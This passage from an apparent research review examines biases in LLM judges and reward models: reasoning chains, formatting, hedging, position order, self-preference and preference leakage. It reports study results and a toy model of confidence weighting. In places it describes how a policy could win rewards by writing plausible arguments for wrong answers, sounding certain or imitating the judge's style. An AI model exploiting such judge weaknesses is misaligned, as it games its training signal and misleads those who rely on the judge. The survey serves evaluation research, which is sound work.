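Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Showing this reasoning to the judge should in principle help, because the judge can check each step. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this on 500 factual questions from the public dataset Natural Questions. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

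The share of "certain" replies, which the study calls the pass rate, reflects both the judge's verdict and its confidence. A judge would reply "uncertain" both when it rates an answer as wrong and when it cannot tell whether the answer is right. The pass rate is still closer to a measure of confidence than a choice between two answers is.

| Writer of answers and reasoning | Judge | Pass rate, answer only | Pass rate with reasoning | Agreement with truth, answer only | Agreement with reasoning |
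|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 93.6% | 54.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 52.8% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 69.8% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

Only 35.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers were correct. Without the reasoning, the judge, Qwen3-8B, passed about 76% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones. With the reasoning, it passed 99% and 91%. The judge said "certain" more often, but this was less informative because the gap in pass rates between correct and wrong answers shrank from about 19 percentage points to 8.

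Stronger judges did better with reasoning from a weak writer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used Qwen3-8B's reasoning to catch many mistakes, although it also rejected more correct answers. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger writer, the same judge accepted far more wrong answers than before. Its skepticism apparently depended on how easy the flaws in the reasoning were to see.

The pattern was similar on competition mathematics when half the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 70.7% to 92.1%, and its agreement with the truth fell from 67.9% to 57.9%. On easy arithmetic, where about 95% of the answers were correct, agreement rose with the pass rate. That is weak evidence of better judging, because a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the truth about 95% of the time.

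The length added by a chain of reasoning doesn't alone explain these results. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including the facts that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days and that adults typically have 206 bones. This made the reasoning longer but less coherent. When the sentences came at the start, all six judges tested passed fewer answers. The pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% with Qwen3-8B as the judge, and from 48.6% to 18.4% with GPT-4o. The sentences had a weaker effect at the end of the reasoning, where Qwen3-32B's pass rate rose slightly.

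A surface cue may not explain the rise in the pass rate. A plausible argument is some evidence for an answer, so a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge might reasonably become more confident after reading one. This is a danger in training because a policy can learn to write plausible arguments for wrong answers.

### Formatting and style

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting to test structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They measured how much the two versions of an answer differed in each cue and correlated that difference with which version won. The average correlation across these four cues and length was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model tended to favor the version with more of a cue, while people tended slightly to reject it.

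These averages are misleading about formatting. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. Models and people disagreed on 12.6% of the structure pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five cues. Lists can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for them isn't clearly a mistake. When the researchers retrained the reward models to resist structure, disagreement with people rose to 17.3%, although the sample was so small that the rise could be due to chance.

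The bias is much clearer for other cues. Reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. Prompted judges chose the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. Bharadwaj and colleagues call disagreement with people "miscalibration", but they don't measure confidence. They count only which version gets the higher reward, not how much higher it is.

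The reward models' training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained a list, human annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A model could learn from this that jargon is a weak sign of quality and then rely on it far too heavily.

In the polishing test by Li and colleagues, a more formal and authoritative tone changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts. This may be weak evidence on whether judges favor polished writing. For an outside benchmark, the researchers polished both answers in each pair, and if they did the same here, neither answer gained an advantage.

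Judges differ in how much a given style affects them, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, investigated why. They didn't edit answers. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of existing answers, first overall and then separately on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. For each judge j they fitted the model

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers A}) \approx \sigma(b_j + w_j^\top d_j)$$

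where d_j records which answer the judge thought had more of each attribute, w_j contains one weight per attribute, and b_j is a constant. A large weight means that the attribute is a strong predictor of that judge's overall choices.

Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons in an analysis that excluded two judges with severe position bias. They differed more in how they weighted the attributes. Each judge's weights were very similar when the researchers fitted them to separate halves of the data (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61.

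This suggests that judges can recognize that an answer is longer or better formatted and still disagree about whether that makes it better. The preference for verbosity also varied across preference datasets. More verbose answers tended to win in Nectar, which has AI-generated labels, and to lose in part of PPE, a benchmark for reward models. To adapt judges to this variation, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights from a dataset's own labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

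The weights describe statistical patterns, so they can't show that adding a list or a paragraph would change a verdict. Attributes such as detail and verbosity tend to occur together, so a weight on one may partly reflect the other. The fitted probability measures how predictable the judge's choice is from the attributes, which is different from the judge's confidence. A judge could be very sure of a choice that is hard to predict from the attributes.

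### Hedging

Hedging experiments change how confident an answer sounds. They usually measure whether the judge's verdict changes, without recording how confident the judge is, which can be different from how confident the answer sounds. For example, a judge that knows some arithmetic can be almost certain that the answer "I'm not sure, but the first prime number above 50 is 53" is correct.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the first benchmark for this cue. GPT-4o inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident that" into answers, and human annotators checked that the results read naturally. One part of the benchmark has 2,000 answers to factual questions, which judges mark right or wrong using a reference answer. The other has 823 pairs in which only one answer follows an instruction correctly. Judges compared each pair in both orders.

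The table shows the judges' accuracy on correct answers by GPT-4 and on the pairs, with and without a hedge in the correct answer.

| Judge | Single answer, no hedge | Single answer, hedged | Pair, no hedge | Pair, correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
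| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedges generally affected larger models less, but the judging format also mattered. GPT-4o lost 19 points when it scored single answers and only 5 when it compared two, while Llama-3-70B lost 3 points on single answers and 16.5 on pairs. A developer therefore can't test a judge in one format and assume it will treat hedges the same way in the other.

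People barely reacted to the hedges: on a sample of 100 questions, their accuracy was 87.3% without a hedge and 87.0% with one. The AI judge's penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

All five judges also became less accurate, by 2.4 to 9.6 points, when only the correct answer in a pair contained an expression of certainty. This suggests that judges don't simply reward answers that sound sure of themselves. Clumsy wording may explain part of the drop. One edited answer reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a careful reader might mark down for its style. Hedges reduced accuracy more than expressions of certainty did, so clumsiness probably isn't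 the whole explanation.

The judges in EMBER are now old. Fein and colleagues provide newer evidence from five reward models, comparing answers that began "The answer is..." with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

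Whether that second preference is a bias depends on what the judge is supposed to reward. EMBER treats any effect of a hedge as an error, because the hedge doesn't change whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues start from a different ideal, in which the rewards r follow the order

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

where C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty. On this view a reward model may favor directness when the answer is right, but should favor a hedge when it is wrong, since a warning limits the harm that a wrong answer can do. Training against a reward model with this ordering would encourage a policy to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. The models as they stand encourage it to sound sure in both cases.

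In a related test, the researchers attached "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They then checked whether the preferred label matched the reward model's ability to pick the right answer. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the best model and near zero for the worst. Removing the directions associated with these labels, as with verbosity, raised the correlation for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from 0.18 to 0.39. Removal at the same strength lowered the best model's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because that model's label preference already carried useful information.

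Prompted judges from 2025 seem to favor one kind of hedge. For a quarter of the questions in their benchmark, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o create the flawed answer by removing qualifications, so that "often" might become "always". Each of the seven judges preferred the qualified answer in 94% to 99% of these pairs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers, accuracy was 5 to 26 points lower.

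The hedge in "This drug is safe for most adults" limits the claim, and removing it makes the sentence false. "I'm not sure, but this drug is safe for most adults" makes the same claim and adds that the writer is unsure. A judge can reward the first kind of hedge and still penalize the second. The reward-model results don't establish how current prompted judges treat the second kind, because reward models and prompted judges produce their verdicts differently.

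### Can a change in verdicts stand in for a change in confidence?

The table collects the main results from experiments that edited the answer, the reasoning or the model.

| Study | Cue | Judge | Outcome measured | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Flawed answer padded to twice its length | Seven prompted judges | Verdict | 5.9% to 41.4% of verdicts changed |
| Li and colleagues | More formal, authoritative tone | Same seven judges | Verdict | 2.0% to 9.4% of verdicts changed |
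| Fein and colleagues | Correct answer made verbose | Five reward models | Verdict | Older model rewarded length; several newer ones penalized it |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Longer version of an answer | Four reward models | Verdict | Preferred in 60.1% of pairs (people: 33.7%) |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | More structured version | Four reward models | Verdict | Preferred in 89.5% of pairs (people: about the same) |
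| Tu and colleagues | Reasoning by Qwen3-32B shown | Qwen3-8B | "Certain" or "uncertain", a mix of verdict and confidence | "Certain" rose from 63.8% to 93.6% |
| Tu and colleagues | Reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1 shown | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same mix | "Certain" rose from 48.8% to 69.8% |
| *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* | Hedge in the correct answer of a pair | Five prompted judges | Verdict | Accuracy fell by 5.0 to 30.2 points |
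| Fein and colleagues | Hedge in the correct answer | Five reward models | Verdict | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Fein and colleagues | Directions for surface cues removed from the model | Five reward models | Margin | Average margin generally narrowed |

Only the last row concerns a reward model's margin, which the sigmoid turns into confidence. After Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, hedging and position, the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers generally narrowed, while accuracy changed by no more than about a point. This is only suggestive evidence that surface cues had been inflating the models' confidence, because removing almost any direction that the reward depends on would shrink the gaps somewhat.

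For reward models, a changed verdict does imply changed confidence, because both come from the same margin, but confidence can change without changing the verdict. Suppose padding adds 0.5 to the reward of answer B. If B was 1.0 behind, A still wins, but confidence in A falls from 0.73 to 0.62. If B was 1.0 ahead, B still wins, and confidence in B rises from 0.73 to 0.82. The verdict changes only if B was less than 0.5 behind. If B was 0.2 behind, for example, A's win at 0.55 becomes B's win at 0.57. A count of changed verdicts would include only this last pair, even though confidence in the winner changed more in the other two.

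A prompted judge's verdict can also change while its confidence stays the same. When swapping the order of two passages changed the winner, the judges Yu and colleagues tested were usually almost certain of both verdicts. An edit for length or hedging could also change the winner and leave the judge just as certain.

Padding an answer can make it win more often while making the judge less confident. For example, suppose that on each of 100 pairs, a judge picks answer B in 30% of repeated runs, and in 45% after B is padded. A verdict study would correctly report the 15-point rise as a bias toward length. Yet the judge still favors A on every pair, and its confidence in that choice has fallen from 0.70 to 0.55. Its confidence would rise only if the padded answer was already ahead, or if padding put it further ahead than it had been behind.

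## Swap and authorship experiments: position and similarity to the judge's own writing

Padding an answer or adding a hedge can also change its quality, so a change in the judge's verdict may not show bias. Position avoids this problem because a researcher can move an answer from first place to second without changing its text. Stated authorship is just as easy to change, by telling the judge that it wrote an answer or that another model did. Similarity to the judge's own writing is harder to study because changing it requires changing the text.

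### Position matters most when the judge sees little difference

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, which has the same main title as Soumik's later paper, tested 15 judges on answers from about 40 models across 22 tasks, in more than 150,000 judgments. An answer's position affected verdicts more than chance would explain, and the size of the effect varied widely between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text in the prompt.

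A simple model suggests why the gap matters. Let q be the judge's margin in favor of answer A without any influence from position, and let b be a bonus for whichever answer comes first. Then

$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(q + b), \qquad P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(q - b)$$

Suppose b is 0.5. If A is only slightly better (q = 0.2), the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.67 when A comes first, and picks B with a confidence of 0.57 when B comes first. If A is much better (q = 2), the judge picks A in both orders, but its confidence is 0.92 when A comes first and 0.82 when B comes first, so position biases its confidence without changing its verdict.

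In this model, q is the difference the judge perceives, which can be small even when one answer is plainly wrong. An audit by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), *Reliability without Validity*, supports this reading. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or minimized. For 17 of the judges, they ran each comparison three to five times and in both orders. The table shows seven of these judges.

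| Judge | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after swap, JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
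| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |

Across the 17 judges, swapping the order of the answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair contains a subtle mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always chose the correct answer, were more stable on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Unless a judge detects the mistake, the two answers look alike and their order can determine the verdict. Part of the link between accuracy and stability is arithmetic, though, because when a swap changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

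### Why repeat agreement can mislead

Repeat reliability in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every run gives the same verdict and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of the 17 judges, yet it changed the most verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox. They found it in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both had reliability above 0.95 and position-bias scores above 0.10 (0.192 and 0.125, respectively).

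Each of those position-bias scores is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the answer labeled A, over pairs judged in both orders. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, the pair adds one win for each position. Without ties, then, only changed verdicts can move the share away from 0.5, and the score can't exceed half the rate of changed verdicts. For Qwen that limit would be about 0.095, half the reported score. Ties may explain the discrepancy, since judges could declare them on MT-Bench, and a tie lowers A's share of wins without any position effect. The rates of changed verdicts are therefore safer evidence, and they still show a judge whose verdicts are almost perfectly repeatable but depend heavily on order.

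Running the judge repeatedly in the same order can't reveal position bias, because the position bonus b is the same in every run. With A always first, more runs give a more precise estimate of σ(q + b), but the developer wants σ(q). Averaging the margins from the two orders cancels b.

On JudgeBench, Qwen's individual runs matched its majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but 36.7% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. At least one verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 18% of its verdicts were wrong. A developer who measured confidence by repeating the prompt in one order would have given most of these errors a confidence close to 1. Token probabilities had the same weakness in Yu and colleagues' swap test.

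The audit is an extreme case because it ran every judge at temperature 0, where a model almost always chooses its most likely next token. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A higher temperature would make Qwen's verdicts vary on close pairs, so repeat agreement would be more informative, but it wouldn't remove the position bonus.

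Random variation can also look like position bias. Minimax M2.7 changed 18.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts after a swap, almost as many as Qwen. But its repeat reliability was only 0.888, so some of those verdicts might have changed without a swap, which would rarely have happened with Qwen. A policy can't choose where its answer appears in the prompt, but the judge's position errors still enter the policy's training data, and they can look trustworthy when the judge repeats the same verdict.

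The audit's result on length seems to conflict with the padding experiments. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. It was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B, yet padding the flawed answer changed 34% of that model's verdicts in the test by Li, Liu and colleagues. Across naturally written answers, the correlation can be near zero despite a length bias if the longer answers have other faults that offset it. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared.

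### A very confident judge from the same family

The most direct evidence that a judge is surer about writing like its own comes from Xie and colleagues, who recorded token probabilities. Six general-purpose judges scored Llama-2-7B's answers to the MT-Bench questions, then compared them with Llama-2-13B's answers. Llama-2-70B, the one judge from the same family, had an average confidence of 0.953 when scoring. The average for all six judges was 0.654, or 0.594 without Llama-2-70B.

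Xie and colleagues suggest that shared training data and similar language made the judge more familiar with these answers, and therefore more confident. But in this part of the study, every answer came from a Llama-2 model. A judge that is confident about everything would have produced the same figure. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need

$$D = [c(J,F) - c(J,O)] - [c(K,F) - c(K,O)]$$

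where c is average confidence, J is Llama-2-70B, K is the group of other judges, F is a set of answers from the Llama-2 family, and O is a comparable set from other families. The first difference removes J's general level of confidence. The second removes any tendency for F to be easier to judge. The MT-Bench experiment supplies c(J,F) = 0.953 and c(K,F) = 0.594 but neither of the other two terms.

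The study's other results provide a partial check. For a separate test called Olympic 2024, the researchers collected 220 pairs of answers from Gemma, InternLM, Qwen and Mistral models to questions about the 2024 Olympics.

| Judge | Score given to Llama-2-7B (0–9) | Confidence when scoring Llama-2-7B | Confidence comparing two Llama-2 models | Confidence on Olympic pairs | Accuracy on Olympic pairs at 0.8 confidence or above |
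|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.41 | 0.417 | 0.699 | 0.968 | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.04 | 0.605 | 0.776 | 0.986 | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.29 | 0.629 | 0.848 | 0.977 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.25 | 0.644 | 0.791 | 0.981 | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.88 | 0.953 | 0.908 | 0.973 | 57.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 5.88 | 0.675 | 0.762 | 0.978 | 66.8% |

Llama-2-70B was just as confident on the Olympic pairs, where no answer came from its own family. But the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving these verdicts, which raised every judge's confidence to nearly the same level, so the comparison isn't clean. Reasoning first had a similar effect on family answers. In a second test with Llama-2-7B's answers, changing the prompt to ask for reasoning first raised Llama-3-70B's confidence from 0.548 to 0.975, which closed the gap with Llama-2-70B, at 0.966.

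The last column also suggests that Llama-2-70B is overconfident in general. When it was at least 80% confident on the Olympic pairs, it was right less often than any of the other five judges. Llama-3-70B, from the next generation of the same family, had ordinary confidence when it scored Llama-2-7B, so a family connection alone didn't produce the effect.

Xie and colleagues also asked the judges to state their confidence and measured agreement over 5, 10 and 20 runs. Llama-2-70B was the most confident of the six judges on every measure. These tests confirm that it was unusually confident, but they used the same Llama-2 pairs, so they can't show why. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that similarity raises confidence.

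### Familiarity, recognition or real quality

There is more evidence on judges' verdicts than on their confidence. Many studies find that judges favor their own answers, which is called self-preference. There are three main explanations. The judge may rate text higher when it is familiar, as its own writing is. It may recognize the text as its own and favor it for that reason. Or its answers may be better, in which case favoring them is not a bias.

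Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, make the case for familiarity. They measure it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For an answer y with n tokens to a prompt x,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the judge gives each token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the judge would have predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 10 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

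The researchers first used conversations from Chatbot Arena to measure self-preference in eight judges. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's own answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time, a difference of 52 percentage points. Real differences in quality may explain part of the gap. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so it was usually the better one, and the exceptions may have been close calls that any judge would find difficult.

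When pairs were grouped by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, most judges chose the lower-perplexity answer more often. Four of the six older open models in the main analysis showed this preference more strongly than people did. At similar perplexity differences, most judges treated their own answers much like answers from other models, which suggests that predictability matters more than authorship.

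The second analysis didn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because its perplexities weren't available. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable text more than people did but slightly undervalued its own answers, so a preference for low perplexity doesn't always produce self-preference. The results are also correlations. Clear, conventional writing is easy to predict, and a judge could favor it for its clarity rather than for its predictability.

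### When the judge's own answer is objectively wrong

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges decide whether answers met specific criteria. On two of their three benchmarks, a program can determine whether an answer meets a criterion. IFEval checks instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench runs tests on code. To set aside real differences in quality, the researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. They divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference in verdicts. They didn't record the judges' confidence.

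GPT-5 had the highest ratio, about 20. It wrongly passed 38% of the LiveCodeBench tests that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for code by unrelated models. On IFEval, the 12 ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and most were consistent with no self-preference.

A strong model's failures may be unusually hard to spot, which would raise its ratio even without favoritism. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude's (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8). Test difficulty therefore can't fully explain the result, but the two programs may have failed the same test for different reasons.

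That leaves a fourth explanation, shared mistakes. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when writing the code, it may misread it the same way when judging the code. The error would then look correct to it, regardless of the program's style or who it thought wrote it. Removing stylistic similarity wouldn't reduce this kind of self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues also tested familiarity and recognition with nine open models. To test familiarity, they took the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge and compared the judge's own answers in that quarter with the others. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written an answer, then split its own answers by its reply. The table gives the self-preference ratios, including those for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

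| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own answers it recognized | Own answers it didn't recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity explained all of the self-preference, the ratios in the first column should be close to 1. The LiveCodeBench ratio is clearly higher, although its 95% interval is wide (1.10 to 2.61). The group also covers a quarter of all answers, so a judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others in it. For HealthBench and IFEval, the ratios are close enough to 1 that familiarity could account for most of whatever self-preference there was.

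Recognition made a large difference on LiveCodeBench and a smaller one on HealthBench, but on IFEval the intervals overlap. Causation could also run the other way, because a judge that rates an answer highly may be more likely to identify it as its own.

No program can check HealthBench answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large judges as a reference. Relative to how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The two Llama judges had ratios below 1, so they were harder on their own answers than on others. Self-preference also increased with answer length. On HealthBench, the ratio across all 12 judges rose from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 1.10 for the longest. On LiveCodeBench, it rose from 0.90 to 5.32. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate.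 An experiment that varies only length could therefore get different results depending on which model wrote the answers.

### Removing the wording and adding a label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models choose prewritten sentences instead of writing their own, so the judge couldn't recognize anyone's style. Ten models each selected 20 story elements, such as an event or a setting, from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

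Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 lower. Much of this reflected quality, since most of the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points, which fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. When they instead kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, they found no significant average effect but large differences, so some judges may still favor their own selections while others mark theirs down.

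In a second experiment, the judge saw a selection labeled, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered scores for those labeled as another model's. These experiments measured scores and did not measure the judges' confidence.

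Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain these results. They are right about the labels, because the judge scored identical content both times. The unlabeled experiment is less decisive. Perplexity measures how predictable an answer's wording is, and all the wording in this experiment came from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared on average, as it should have if familiar wording causes it in ordinary text.

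The researchers repeated the label experiment with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. True authorship made no significant difference. However, the researchers had deliberately paired proposals that the judge scored about equally without labels, so this result isn't evidence that the rewriting removed self-preference.

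The label results show that a belief about authorship can change a score. This can affect training only if the judge forms such a belief. When a model revises and grades its own drafts, the prompt may identify the author. In most other pipelines, the judge would have to recognize its own writing from the text.

Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. If that is right, most of the apparent bias occurs where a well-calibrated judge would have low confidence. But many judges are overconfident on hard questions, so the bias might not show up as low confidence.

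### Judges and the models trained on their answers

A policy can write like a judge even when the two are different models, because developers often train models on answers written by stronger ones. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor "student" models trained on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three teacher models judge the students against each other.

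For each pair of teachers, the preference leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, and the win rate with its own teacher is 20% above that. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both. The last result counts against the idea that every judge favors its own students. GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar enough preferences that it made little difference which of them judged.

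This design provides the kind of comparison that was missing for Llama-2-70B, but for verdicts instead of confidence. Each judge evaluated answers from both its own student and the other teacher's. A student whose answers were simply better would win with both judges and wouldn't raise the score. The score can still include real differences in the judges' criteria. If Gemini gives more weight to detail than GPT-4o does, its student will learn to include more detail, and Gemini will then favor that student's answers.

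The effect increased with the share of teacher-written answers in the training data and was strongest in the smallest students. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur in the teacher's answers, such as formatting. They also found that judges had difficulty recognizing their students' writing. This is evidence for shared style or preferences, rather than recognition, as the explanation, so a policy could benefit from resembling the judge even if the judge doesn't notice the resemblance.

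## What weighting by confidence does to a surface cue: theory and worked examples

If a surface cue makes a judge surer of verdicts it would have given anyway, confidence weighting increases the cue's influence. But a cue can also decide close calls, and weighting gives those verdicts less influence because the judge is unsure of them. A simple model, with invented numbers that describe no real judge, shows how the two effects compete.

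### A model of the judge's margin

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B and arrives at the margin

$$m = a\,q + b\,s$$

Here q is how much better A is than B, s is how much more of the cue A has, and a and b are how strongly the judge responds to each. A wins if m is positive. The judge's confidence in the winner is σ(|m|), and the weight is

$$w = 2\sigma(|m|) - 1$$

which is the weight that *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses. It runs from 0 for a coin toss to nearly 1 for a sure verdict. If the judge is calibrated, w is the chance that the verdict is right minus the chance that it is wrong.

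Both examples below use a = 1 and b = 0.5. Exactly one answer in each pair has the cue, so s is +1 or −1. The better answer has the cue in half the pairs, so a judge without the bias would choose the answer with the cue 50% of the time.

In the first example, the quality gap q is always +1 or −1. The cue is too weak to change a verdict, so every label is correct. But the margin is 1.5 when the better answer has the cue and 0.5 when it doesn't, which gives weights of 0.635 and 0.245. The better answer has the cue in 50% of the pairs, and those pairs get about 72% of the total weight.

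Now suppose half the pairs have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.2. Each row of the table describes a quarter of the pairs.

| Quality gap | Better answer has the cue | Size of margin | Verdict | Winner has the cue | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2.5 | Right | Yes | 0.848 |
| 2 | No | 1.5 | Right | No | 0.635 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.7 | Right | Yes | 0.336 |
| 0.2 | No | 0.3 | Wrong | Yes | 0.149 |

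Without weights, 25% of the labels are wrong and the winner has the cue in 75% of pairs. With weights, wrong labels account for about 7.6% of the total weight, and pairs whose winner has the cue account for about 68%. Weighting reduces the bias here, although the cue's share is still well above 50%.

### What decides the direction

The cue's share rises if the pairs won by answers with the cue have a higher average weight than the pairs won by answers without it. If c is 1 when the winner has the cue and 0 otherwise, the change in its share is

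$$\frac{\text{Cov}(w, c)}{E[w]}$$

With equal gaps, the average weights are 0.635 for winners with the cue and 0.245 for the rest. With mixed gaps, they are 0.444 and 0.635 respectively, because many winners with the cue win narrowly.

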